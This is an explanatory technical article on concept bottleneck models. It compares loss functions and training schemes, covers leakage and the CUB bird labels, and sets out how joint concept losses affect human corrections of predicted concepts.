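# Loss functions for training concept bottleneck models, and how they affect concept quality

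## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what makes a concept good?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that first predicts a set of named concepts that a person can understand, and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Given a photograph of a bird, such a model might score "red wing" at 0.9, "curved beak" at 0.1 and "white belly" at 0.2, and then name the species from these scores. The concepts are called a bottleneck because the image can affect the answer only through them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name. Researchers had built similar systems for faces and animals around 2009, but neural networks that predict the answer directly from pixels soon became more accurate.

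People want such models because they make oversight easier: a person can see the concepts behind a prediction and correct a wrong one without retraining the model. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) add in their survey of the field, *What's in the Bottle?*, that the two-step design helps people tell whether the model detected the concepts badly or drew the wrong conclusion from concepts it had detected well. These benefits depend on the score named "red wing" actually tracking the redness of the wing, which the name alone does not guarantee. A concept's meaning depends largely on the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

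### Architecture and notation

We write x for the input (the photograph) and y for the target (the species). Each training photograph also has k concept labels c₁, …, cₖ, where cⱼ is 1 if the bird has concept j and 0 otherwise. The concept encoder g maps the input to predicted concepts, ĉ = g(x). The label predictor f maps the predicted concepts to a predicted answer, ŷ = f(ĉ). The whole model is therefore f(g(x)).

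The encoder g is usually a deep neural network, and the label predictor f is usually simple. For birds, Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer as f. It multiplies each concept score by a weight for each species and adds up the results, so anyone can look up how much "red wing" counts towards a given species. Only the step from concepts to label is transparent, because nothing in the design explains how g computes the concept scores.

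For each concept, g first computes a raw score of any size, the logit ℓ. The sigmoid function, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), then converts the logit to a probability between 0 and 1. For example, a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and a logit of 1.39 becomes 0.8. A soft concept is a continuous score that the model passes to f, either the probability or the logit. A hard concept is a yes or no, which the model can get by thresholding the probability at 0.5. Knab and colleagues found that most published models use soft concepts. A soft score preserves the model's uncertainty, but a low score is ambiguous because it may reflect evidence that the wing is not red, weak evidence that it is, or a wing that is out of sight.

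An intervention replaces a predicted concept with a corrected value and recomputes the answer. If the model scores "red wing" at 0.2 and a birdwatcher can see that the wing is red, the birdwatcher sets the score to 1 and f produces a new prediction. This is slightly harder with logits, because no particular logit means "certainly yes". For bird models that pass logits to f, Koh and colleagues set a concept to the 95th percentile of its training-set logits for a yes and the 5th percentile for a no. They also corrected related concepts together, since knowing the wing's colour settles "red wing", "black wing" and all the other wing colours at once. Because an intervention changes only a number inside the model, it can reveal how the model uses a concept, but not what causes what in nature.

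### Training on a loss

Training adjusts the weights of g and f by gradient descent. The training program runs a batch of photographs through the model (64 at a time in Koh and colleagues' bird experiments), computes the loss, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that would lower it. It repeats this many thousands of times. Training therefore reinforces anything that lowers the loss, whether or not the designers intended it.

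A concept bottleneck model has two losses. The task loss penalises a wrong final answer, and the concept loss penalises predicted concepts that differ from their labels. When training minimises both at once, the total is

task loss + λ × concept loss,

where the weight λ sets how much the concepts count. For yes-or-no concepts the usual concept loss is binary cross-entropy. For one concept in one photograph it is

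−[c ln ĉ + (1 − c) ln(1 − ĉ)],

with ĉ as a probability. Because c is either 0 or 1, only one of the two terms survives. Suppose the label for "red wing" is 1 and the model predicts 0.8. The loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. Had the label been 0, the same prediction would have cost −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The loss grows without limit as the model becomes certain of the wrong answer. Its slope with respect to the logit is simply ĉ − c, here −0.2, so a step of gradient descent raises the logit, and the push weakens as the prediction nears the label.

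The full concept loss adds this up over all concepts and photographs. Koh and colleagues also gave extra weight to the rarer label, because an average bird concept is absent about nine times as often as it is present. An unweighted loss would lead the model to predict "absent" most of the time.

Cross-entropy depends only on the final score and the label. Two encoders that output 0.8 for the same image get the same loss, even if one responds to the bird's wing and the other to the forest behind the bird. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2025) argues that the standard loss constrains the bottleneck's output but not how the features supporting each concept are organised inside the network.

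### Information, and complete concept sets

Many of the faults that newer losses try to correct come down to how much one thing tells you about another. Information theory measures this. Entropy, written H, is the average uncertainty about an outcome before anyone learns it. For an outcome with two possibilities, of probability p and 1 − p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

in units of bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has none. Mutual information, written I, is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

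I(y; c) = H(y) − H(y | c),

where H(y | c) is the uncertainty about y that remains, on average, once c is known.

Take a nature reserve with two species, equally common. Red wings occur on 90% of the birds of one species and on 10% of the other. Before looking at a bird, a visitor is uncertain about its species by 1 bit. After learning whether its wing is red, the visitor faces odds of 90 to 10 one way or the other, which leaves 0.47 bits. Wing colour therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about species. It would carry the full bit if all the birds of one species and none of the other had red wings, and nothing at all if red wings were equally common in both. (With natural logarithms, as in the cross-entropy above, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

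The same measure makes it possible to ask whether a list of concepts is long enough. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced completeness as the degree to which a set of concepts suffices to explain a model's predictions. For concept bottleneck models, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states it as a condition on the task itself:

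I(y; x | c) ≈ 0.

A set of concepts is complete if, once their true values are known, the photograph adds almost no information about the answer. A set that lacks "scales" is incomplete for a model that has to recognise reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete sets are the normal case, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. With an incomplete set, the model loses some accuracy if its predicted concepts contain only the information in their true values. If the model is more accurate than the concepts allow, the missing information has reached f some other way, often by leakage, which is information in a predicted concept that its true value does not contain.

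### The CUB birds and their labels

Much of the evidence about these models comes from one dataset, CUB, which Wah, Branson and colleagues describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph is labelled with the locations of 15 body parts and with 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour or beak shape. The annotators were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, not bird experts. Only one worker filled in the attributes for each photograph, and workers did not always use the same terms. For example, some marked a species' belly as red, while others marked it as rufous, a reddish brown.

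Koh and colleagues cleaned up this noise by majority vote. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wing". They then kept only the attributes that at least ten species had after the vote, which left k = 112 concepts. Later work has largely adopted this version. Its labels are class-level, meaning all birds of a species share the same 112 values. The paper's other dataset, knee x-rays that the model grades for arthritis, has labels for each image, so two knees with the same grade can have different labels for bone spurs.

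Class-level labels assign every bird of a species the same concept values, regardless of its sex, its age or the angle it is seen from. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin et al., 2023) gives the black tern as an example. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts and a minority have white ones, but the majority vote labels them all black underneath. The concept loss then trains the model to predict black underparts even for the white-bellied birds.

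*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the class-level labels with the original annotations and found that they agreed on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Some of the disagreement comes from body parts that are not visible in the photograph, some from real variation within a species, and some from careless annotation, so the original labels are not fully reliable either.

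The species determines all 112 labels, so H(c | y) = 0 in the notation of the previous section. A concept encoder can therefore achieve a perfect concept loss by recognising the species and outputting its labels. The labels also make it unclear whether the concept set is complete. Saralajew and colleagues point out that each species has a different list, so the class-level labels identify the species exactly and, in principle, form a complete set. But they treat CUB as incomplete based on what annotators recorded in each photograph.

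### What concept quality covers

Researchers have not agreed on a formal test of whether a concept is interpretable. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, call this a difficult open problem and use a short list of minimum requirements instead. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) use a somewhat different list in *CBM-Bench*, a suite of measurements for concept bottleneck models, and Espinosa Zarlenga uses a third. Together, the three lists cover five qualities.

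The most obvious criterion is accuracy, meaning that a predicted concept should match its label. But the percentage of correct predictions can be misleading when a concept is rare. If one bird in ten has a red wing, a model that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. Debole and colleagues therefore use the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen bird with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bird without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

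A concept's score should also carry only the information the concept names. For example, the "red wing" score should reveal only what the wing's redness reveals about the species. Researchers disagree about how strict this requirement should be, and Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage (extra information in the scores) when the concept set is incomplete.

Distinctness means that each score tracks its own concept and not other concepts. In an example from Debole and colleagues, a score for "bangs" in photographs of faces should not change with hair colour. Distinct concepts can still be correlated, because some occur together in the world. For example, anything black is also dark. Scores lack distinctness when they overlap in ways that the true concepts do not.

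A concept is grounded if its score depends on the part of the input that shows it. For example, a grounded "red wing" score would change if someone recoloured the wing and left everything else alone.

Finally, when a person sets a concept to its true value, the model's answer should move towards the one an expert would give on the same facts. Espinosa Zarlenga treats this as a check on whether the model uses its concepts at all, because a model could predict every concept well and still reach its answer without using them.

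A concept can be perfectly accurate and still fail on grounding. Suppose a CUB photograph shows a bird with its head behind a leaf. The encoder identifies the species from the plumage and, because every bird of that species is labelled "curved beak", scores that concept at 0.98. The label is 1, so the loss is about 0.02 and the prediction counts as correct, although no beak is visible. The same fault can make corrections less reliable. Saralajew and colleagues explain that during training, the label predictor learns to treat such a score as evidence of the species as a whole. When a person later examines a beak and corrects the score, the label predictor still uses it as evidence of the species, even though the correction was only about the beak.

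## How do the three standard training schemes differ?

A concept bottleneck model has a concept encoder g and a label predictor f, which are trained with a concept loss and a task loss. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of applying these losses. In all three, f learns from the task loss. The schemes differ in whether the task loss also trains g, and in whether f learns from the true concepts or from predicted ones.

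### The three objectives

Write L_C for the concept loss on one photograph, added up over its k concepts, and L_Y for the task loss. Σ adds up over the training photographs. Independent training solves two separate problems:

g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c)

f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y)

Only the concept loss sends gradients to g. The label predictor learns to predict the species using only true concept values, each 0 or 1. At test time these values are unavailable, so it receives the output of g instead, which can be an intermediate value such as 0.8 that never appeared in its training inputs.

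Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f to its output:

g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c)

f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g fixed

The task loss still does not affect g, but f can now adapt to g's errors, for example by giving less weight to a concept that g predicts badly. f also receives g's scores both in training and in use, though the scores are usually more accurate on the photographs g was trained on than on new ones. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, trained sequentially on the CUB birds and found much lower accuracy on test photographs than on training photographs.

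Joint training fits both parts at once:

f and g minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)]

Here gradients from both losses reach g. For a concept with logit ℓ, the slope of the joint loss is

λ(ĉ − c) + ∂L_Y/∂ℓ.

The first term pulls the score towards its label, while the second moves it in whatever direction improves the species prediction. If f is linear and takes logits, the second term equals Σₛ wₛ(pₛ − yₛ), where wₛ is the weight that f gives this concept for species s, pₛ is the predicted probability of that species, and yₛ is 1 for the correct species and 0 for the others. This term approaches zero as the model becomes confident of the correct species.

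Suppose a bird has a red wing, but a slightly lower "red wing" score would help the model name the species, and the second term is 0.002. With λ = 0.01, the two terms cancel when 0.01 × (1 − ĉ) = 0.002, so the score settles at 0.8. With λ = 1, it would settle at 0.998. A smaller λ therefore lets the task loss pull a concept's score further from its label, which is one cause of leakage.

As λ approaches zero, the concept loss drops out and the model becomes an ordinary network with a middle layer of k numbers that no longer correspond to the named concepts. As λ grows without limit, the concept loss alone determines g, and f fits whatever g produces, which amounts to sequential training. No value of λ gives independent training, because the joint objective never uses the true concepts as inputs to f.

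### Results on birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested the schemes on the 112 class-level CUB concepts and on 36,369 knee x-rays. For the birds, g was an Inception-v3 network pretrained on a large general collection of photographs, and f was a single linear layer. For the knees, g was a similarly pretrained ResNet-18, and f was a small three-layer network. The knee model predicted ten features that radiologists grade, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and then the severity of the arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Both of its losses were squared errors. For comparison, they also trained a standard model with the same architecture and no concept loss.

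| Training | Birds: species error | Birds: concept error | Knees: severity error | Knees: concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.240 | 0.034 | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 0.243 | 0.034 | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 0.199 | 0.031 | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard (no concept loss) | 0.175 | – | 0.441 | – |

The bird columns give the fraction of wrong predictions. The knee columns give root mean square errors, measured in grades for severity and in standard deviations for the concepts.

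On the birds, joint training removed most of the gap between the concept models and the standard model, and the difference is several times larger than the variation between training runs. Concept errors were nearly the same under all three schemes. Independent and sequential training fit g identically, so any difference between their concept errors is due to chance. Joint training had a slightly lower concept error, even though the task loss also affects its concept predictions. One likely reason is that the CUB labels follow from the species, so whatever helps g recognise the species also helps it predict the labels. The knee labels differ from image to image, and the joint model's concept error on them was slightly higher.

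On the knees, going through concepts cost no accuracy at all. The sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard model. Koh and colleagues offered a partial explanation from a simplified case, in which the concepts are a noisy linear function of d input features and the target is a noisy linear function of the k concepts. With unlimited data, the extra error of an independently trained model, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

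((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where σ_C² and σ_Y² are the variances of the noise in the concepts and in the target. If there are a tenth as many concepts as features, and the concepts have a tenth of the target's noise, the ratio is at most 0.18. Concepts help most when they are few and cleanly labelled. The result covers only linear models whose concepts contain everything relevant to the target, so it does not carry over directly to photographs of birds.

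The three schemes were also about equally robust to misleading backgrounds. The team pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, and reassigned the backgrounds at test time. The standard model's error rose to 0.627, compared with 0.482 for the joint and independent models and 0.496 for the sequential model.

### What happens when a person corrects the concepts

The schemes differ more once someone corrects the concepts. In the knee experiment, Koh and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with the radiologists' values, one at a time. Correcting two of the ten reduced the severity error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model had a slightly higher error than the other two before any corrections, but the lowest error once all ten concepts were corrected.

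This reversal follows from the inputs used to train f. An independently trained f learns from true concepts, so corrected concepts match its training inputs but predicted ones do not. A sequentially or jointly trained f learns from predicted concepts, so each correction gives it a kind of input it was not trained on. The scheme with the best accuracy without intervention is therefore not necessarily the best when a person plans to correct concepts.

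A jointly trained model can get worse when someone corrects its predicted concepts. A second joint knee model was trained with λ = 0.01, which gave the severity grade far more weight than the concepts. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased its error. The predicted values had drifted from their labels, and f had come to depend on the drifted values.

The architecture of f also affects how much corrections help, for reasons nobody has fully explained. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer f of the knee models with a linear one, corrections helped less, although accuracy before correction was about the same. They concluded that task accuracy and concept accuracy together are not enough to predict how much a model will benefit from corrections.

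Later evidence mostly supports the advantage of independent training. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* repeated the comparison and found that corrections generally worked best with independent training. On SkinCon, a set of 3,230 photographs of skin disease, corrections raised the average error of sequential and joint models regardless of which concepts were corrected first. Trying four values of λ between 0.01 and 5 did not prevent this. The likely cause is that the 22 concepts leave out much of what separates benign from malignant disease. However, *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) found that all three schemes responded similarly to corrections on synthetic data and on chest x-rays.

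It is also possible to give f some practice on true concepts without abandoning joint training. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, added a third term to the joint loss,

α L_Y(f(c), y),

which is the loss that f minimises under independent training, with a weight α. Park tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and measured task accuracy averaged over the whole course of correcting the concepts. With α = 1, this average rose by one to two points in each of three models, for example from 81.9% to 82.9% in a model with hard concepts. Accuracy before any correction barely changed. That makes the term a cheap remedy for part of the mismatch, though the test covers only one dataset.

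### Logits, probabilities and the percentile rule

In the bird experiments, the independent f was trained on concept values of zero and one, while the sequential and joint f took logits. So to correct a concept for the latter two, Koh and colleagues set its logit to the 95th percentile of that concept's training logits for a "yes" and the 5th percentile for a "no". This keeps the new value within the range f received in training.

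The rule works better for some rare concepts than for others. If one bird in ten has a red wing and g ranks the birds well, the 95th percentile is the score of a typical red-winged bird. But the rarest CUB concepts belong to only ten of the 200 species, or about 5% of the birds. The 95th percentile then lies near the border between birds that have the concept and birds that lack it, so a person's definite "yes" becomes a borderline score. A "no", by contrast, becomes a score more extreme than those of nearly all the birds that lack the concept.

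Corrections improved the independent and sequential bird models but not the joint one, and Koh and colleagues suspected that the percentile rule was partly responsible. To check, they trained another joint model with the same λ but gave f probabilities instead of logits, so that a correction could be a 0 or a 1. This model responded to corrections, but its error before any correction was 0.224, compared with 0.199 for the original joint model. The change removed more than half of the joint model's lead over the sequential model, whose error was 0.243. They guessed that the sigmoid function makes training harder because it flattens out for large scores, leaving little gradient.

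The team also set all the concepts about a part of the bird to 0 when that part was out of sight. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* tested this step on photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. The error rose to more than seven times its original level. An unseen black wing is still labelled black at the class level, so setting that concept to 0 makes it wrong. Results that include this step understate how well a model responds to accurate corrections.

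The percentile rule is still in use. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) applied it to all their models with soft concepts.

### How to choose λ

Designers usually train several joint models with different values of λ and compare them on held-out images. Koh and colleagues kept the model with the best task accuracy among those that still predicted concepts well, which gave λ = 1 for the knees and λ = 0.01 for the birds. Park tried λ = 0.1, 0.3 and 1 and chose by task accuracy alone. Neither procedure tests corrections, although a poor choice of λ can badly affect them, as it did in the knee model with λ = 0.01.

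A λ of 0.01 worked for birds and failed for knees because the effect of λ depends on the scale of the two losses. The concept loss is summed over concepts, so this λ gives the average concept's loss a weight of 1.12 relative to the task loss with 112 bird concepts, but only 0.1 with ten knee concepts. The kind of loss also matters, since squared errors and cross-entropies have different typical sizes. A λ from one paper is therefore a poor guide to another dataset.

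In Park's CIFAR-10 experiment, which used 143 concepts, the concept loss on a test photograph was about 34 and the task loss was about 0.8. Even at λ = 0.1, the concept loss contributed over four times as much to the total loss as the task loss did. Raising λ from 0.1 to 3 lowered task accuracy from 75.0% to 69.3%, while concept accuracy stayed between 86.1% and 86.5%. The lowest λ also gave the best accuracy over the course of the corrections. This seems to contradict the knee result, but the concept loss still made up most of the total at that setting. Park's model also passes plain yes-or-no values to f, which leaves less room for a concept to drift from its meaning.

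Some recent methods set the scale automatically. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) multiplies λ by the running average of the task loss and divides it by the running average of the concept loss. At the default of λ = 1, the two losses then contribute equally throughout training, regardless of the number of concepts. But equal losses can still have unequal gradients, which determine how the model's parameters change. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) instead uses the relative sizes of the gradients to set the weight of each extra loss once, at the first training step where that loss has any effect.

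Raising λ, the weight on the concept loss, generally reduces leakage, but only up to a point. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) found that leakage fell steadily as λ rose. Alshami and colleagues found the same on PartImageNet, a dataset of objects with labelled parts, but almost no effect on CUB. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that leakage falls to a minimum and stays there over a range of λ. Above that range, task accuracy can fall and leakage sometimes rises again. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) recommends values between 1 and 2.5 for its own model, as a compromise between poor task predictions at high λ and poor concepts at low λ. The useful range has to be found separately for each dataset and architecture.

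### Which scheme recent work uses

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 uses joint training, including Park, Kalampalikis and colleagues and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). The usual reason is accuracy, though the gain can be small. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared all three schemes on photographs of manufactured goods and chose joint training because it detected defects slightly better than independent training. Joint training also suits adding a new loss, because a term that links the concepts to the answer can act on both parts of the model at once.

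Sequential training appeals to researchers who care more about what the concepts mean. Zhang and colleagues chose it as a compromise because the task loss cannot distort the concepts and f still learns from predicted scores. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) likewise describes it as the scheme that keeps concepts faithful to their labels. This is true of the training signal, but concepts that match their labels also reproduce the labels' faults, such as the "curved beak" label on a bird whose head is hidden.

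Independent training is now less common as a final choice, despite its good record with corrections. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) is an exception. It studies how a model should choose which concepts to ask a person about, reports its main results for independently trained models, and finds similar patterns in jointly trained ones.

Several teams combine the schemes. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, found that an attacker could make tiny changes to an image that altered the predicted concepts but not the answer, and that this was easier with a joint model than a sequential one. They therefore trained g alone for the first half of training, then g and f together at a lower learning rate. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* reverses the order, training both jointly first, then freezing g and refitting f. Refitting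 adapts f to the final concept scores but cannot undo the task loss's earlier effects on g.

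## What is lost when each concept is scored separately?

All three training schemes use the same concept loss: one cross-entropy per concept, added up. Each cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities:

Σⱼ −ln p(cⱼ | x) = −ln [p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x) × … × p(cₖ | x)].

The product of the separate concept probabilities equals the probability of the whole list of concepts only if the concepts are independent given the input. This is rarely true of real birds, because someone who has already seen the photograph can usually still infer something about the bird's belly from learning that its breast is yellow.

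### The price of independence

Suppose a bird's wings are either red or black, never both, and a photograph is too blurred to show which, so each colour is equally likely. With separate scoring, the loss is lowest when "red wing" and "black wing" both score 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.25 to each of four combinations, which are red only, black only, both and neither. Half of the probability goes to the last two, which are impossible. Whichever colour is correct, the loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.386 nats. A model that scores the two concepts together can give 0.5 to each possible combination, for a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.693 nats.

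The difference, 0.693 nats or one bit, is the mutual information between the two concepts given the photograph, because knowing one colour settles the other. For k concepts, the lowest average loss under separate scoring exceeds the lowest joint loss by

Σⱼ H(cⱼ | x) − H(c | x).

This is zero when the photograph makes every concept certain, so separate scoring loses nothing on clear images. Separate scoring also doesn't make any individual concept's score worse. In the example, 0.5 is the right probability for each colour, so testing one concept at a time would reveal no error.

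The problem appears when the label predictor f combines the concepts. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of "fur" and "scales", which exclude each other. A model with soft concepts can learn that two intermediate scores mean the animal has one or the other. A model with hard concepts samples a yes or no for each concept separately, so f sometimes receives a yes for both. The paper gives this as one of two reasons why hard concepts tend to produce less accurate answers, the other being incomplete concept sets.

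Separate scoring also makes corrections less effective. If a birdwatcher tells the model that the blurred wing is red, the score for "black wing" stays at 0.5. Koh and colleagues avoided this by correcting all the wing colours at once, but that does not help when related concepts are in different groups, such as a yellow breast and a yellow belly.

Errors on real photographs are far from independent. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that a standard model predicted 96.4% of individual CUB concepts correctly, but got all 112 right in only 36.4% of photographs. If the errors were independent, it would have got all 112 right in only about 2%. The errors cluster in certain photographs, so finding one is a reason to doubt the model's other predictions for that photograph.

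### Losses for the whole list of concepts

The most direct remedy is to predict the concepts in a fixed order and let each prediction depend on the earlier ones. Havasi and colleagues call this an autoregressive model. Its concept loss is

−Σⱼ ln p(cⱼ | x, c₁, …, cⱼ₋₁),

which makes no assumption of independence. For the blurred wing, "red" costs 0.693 nats, and "black" then costs nothing because its value is already settled. To make a prediction, the model draws the concepts one at a time, feeding each draw into the next.

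Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed the order. Their encoder predicts a normal distribution over all k logits, with a mean μ for each logit and a covariance for each pair. Training draws S sets of logits from this distribution and computes

−ln [(1/S) Σₛ exp(−Lₛ)],

where Lₛ is the ordinary sum of cross-entropies for draw s. The formula averages probabilities across draws before taking the logarithm, and this is what allows concepts to depend on each other. If the two wing-colour logits vary widely and in opposite directions, about half of the draws say "red, not black" with near certainty and the rest say the reverse. The average probability of the true combination is then close to 0.5, and the loss is close to 0.693. The full objective adds the task loss and a penalty on entries of the inverse covariance matrix, which discourages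 dependencies that the data do not support. The covariance can be the same for all images or differ from one image to the next.

Xu and colleagues instead trained networks to compute an energy, a number that is low when two things fit together. One network scores the image with the species, another scores the image with each concept, and a third captures the dependencies by scoring the whole list of concepts with the species. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses, each of which lowers the energy of the true combination relative to the alternatives. With 112 concepts there are about 5 × 10³³ possible lists, so the third loss compares the true list with a sample of the others. To make a prediction, the program searches by gradient descent for concepts and a species that give a low total energy, then rounds them to definite values.

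Park's latent class model explains dependencies by a hidden type. Each of M latent classes is a typical combination of concepts, such as "black wings and a black body", and nobody labels these classes in advance. Within a class the concepts are independent, so

p(c | x) = Σₘ πₘ(x) Πⱼ p(cⱼ | x, m),

where πₘ(x) is the probability that the image belongs to class m, and Π multiplies over the concepts. Two equally likely classes, one with red wings and one with black, give the blurred photograph a loss of 0.693. The sum has only M terms, so training can compute the loss exactly. The full objective has three terms:

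−ln p(y | x) − λ ln p(c | x) − α ln p(y | c).

These are the task loss, the joint concept loss and the term, described earlier, that gives f practice on true concepts.

A cheaper option is to make concepts compete without modelling their joint probability. Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the cross-entropies with

−ln [Σ₊ exp(sⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)],

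where sⱼ is the score of concept j, the upper sum covers only concepts that belong to the image's class, the lower sum covers all concepts, and τ controls how sharply the scores compete. For two exclusive colours this also costs 0.693. With several concepts present, however, one very high score can satisfy most of the loss and leave the other present concepts with little reason to rise. Nor does the loss provide a rule for updating one concept when a person corrects another.

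### How one correction reaches the others

In an autoregressive model, how the other concepts are updated after a correction depends on the corrected concept's place in the order. If the first concept is corrected, the model can simply predict the later ones again. Correcting a later concept also changes the probabilities of the earlier ones, but no simple formula gives the new values. The model has to draw many lists of concept values and give more weight to those that fit the correction. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* describes this procedure as importance-weighted sampling.

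A normal distribution does have such a formula. If a person corrects concept i and its logit moves from μᵢ to a new value ℓᵢ′, then the mean of every other logit moves to

μⱼ + [cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) / var(ℓᵢ)] × (ℓᵢ′ − μᵢ).

A person supplies a yes or no, but the formula takes a logit. Vandenhirtz and colleagues point out a problem with the percentile rule, which sets the logit to its 95th percentile for a "yes". If the predicted logit is already higher than that, a "yes" lowers it and shifts related concepts in the wrong direction. They instead move the logit in the direction of the correction, to the edge of the distribution's 99% confidence region. For a single concept, this is always a move of 2.58 standard deviations. Suppose "yellow breast" and "yellow belly" both have logits of −0.5, or a probability of 0.38, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. Confirming the yellow breast raises its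 logit to 2.08. The belly's logit rises by 0.8 × 2.58 to 1.56, a probability of 0.83.

The energy-based model holds the corrected value fixed and repeats its search over everything else. The latent class model applies Bayes' rule:

new πₘ = πₘ p(cᵢ | x, m) / Σₙ πₙ p(cᵢ | x, n).

Suppose two classes are equally likely. Red wings have a probability of 0.9 in the first class and 0.1 in the second, and a white belly has a probability of 0.8 in the first and 0.1 in the second. When a person confirms red wings, the probability of the first class rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability of a white belly rises from 0.45 to 0.73. This update follows exactly from the model's own probabilities and has no setting to tune.

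### Results and costs

Before any concepts are corrected, scoring them jointly makes a modest difference to accuracy. On CUB, Vandenhirtz and colleagues measured species accuracy of 67.7% with separately scored hard concepts, 69.2% with the autoregressive model and 69.9% with a normal distribution. In Park's experiments, the latent class model reached 72.4%.

The difference is larger when concepts are corrected. Park corrected the most uncertain concept first and averaged accuracy over the whole course of corrections. The test included CIFAR-100, which has small photographs of 100 kinds of objects and uses 892 concepts. CLIP, an image-and-text model, supplied the concept labels for both CIFAR datasets.

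| Model | CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring, hard concepts | 96.0 | 81.9 | 45.2 |
| Energy-based | 86.3 | 75.3 | 33.3 |
| Normal distribution, covariance per image | 98.0 | 83.0 | 48.5 |
| Latent classes | 99.3 | 84.5 | 51.0 |

The energy-based model does worse than separate scoring, even though it models dependencies. Xu and colleagues had already found this on their own datasets, where corrections spread well to other concepts but species accuracy fell behind that of ordinary concept bottleneck models. They attribute the gap to the other models' strict bottlenecks. In the energy-based model, the network that compares the image with the species lets the image influence the answer directly, so corrected concepts affect it less. The model still predicted all 112 concepts correctly in 71.3% of CUB photographs, about twice the standard model's rate.

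The latent class model's largest gain is on CUB, where five corrections brought accuracy to 96.9%, compared with 87.5% for the normal distribution and 76.8% for separate scoring. CUB probably favours the model because class-level labels allow at most 200 different lists of concepts, one per species, and Park considered models with up to 200 latent classes. Compared with separate scoring, the latent class model reduced the average joint concept loss from 16.6 to 1.2 nats on CUB, but only from 49.4 to 33.2 on CIFAR-10, where labels vary from image to image.

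Part of the lead also comes from the third term of Park's loss, which the other models in the table did not have. When Park added this term to the normal distribution model on CIFAR-10, the model's average rose to 84.0%, close to the latent class model's 84.5%. Without the term, the latent class model scored 82.7%, slightly below the normal distribution model's 83.0%. The evidence that joint scoring helps corrections is therefore stronger than the evidence for latent classes in particular. On both CIFAR datasets, though, the normal distribution model lost accuracy during the first few corrections, while the latent class model did not. Park attributes this loss to the size of the logit shift, which can push related concepts too far when the corrected concept was very uncertain.

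The methods differ more in speed and memory than in accuracy. Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that the autoregressive model took 15 times as long as the others to make predictions on CUB. Their own model, which uses a normal distribution, was as fast as separate scoring, but it needs a covariance for every pair of concepts, so its memory use grows with k². In Park's measurements with 900 concepts, its concept layer had 104 million parameters, compared with 243,000 for ten latent classes. Correcting ten concepts in a batch of 512 images took about 1.2 seconds with the normal distribution and 3 milliseconds with latent classes. Training took two to three times as long with latent classes as with separate scoring.

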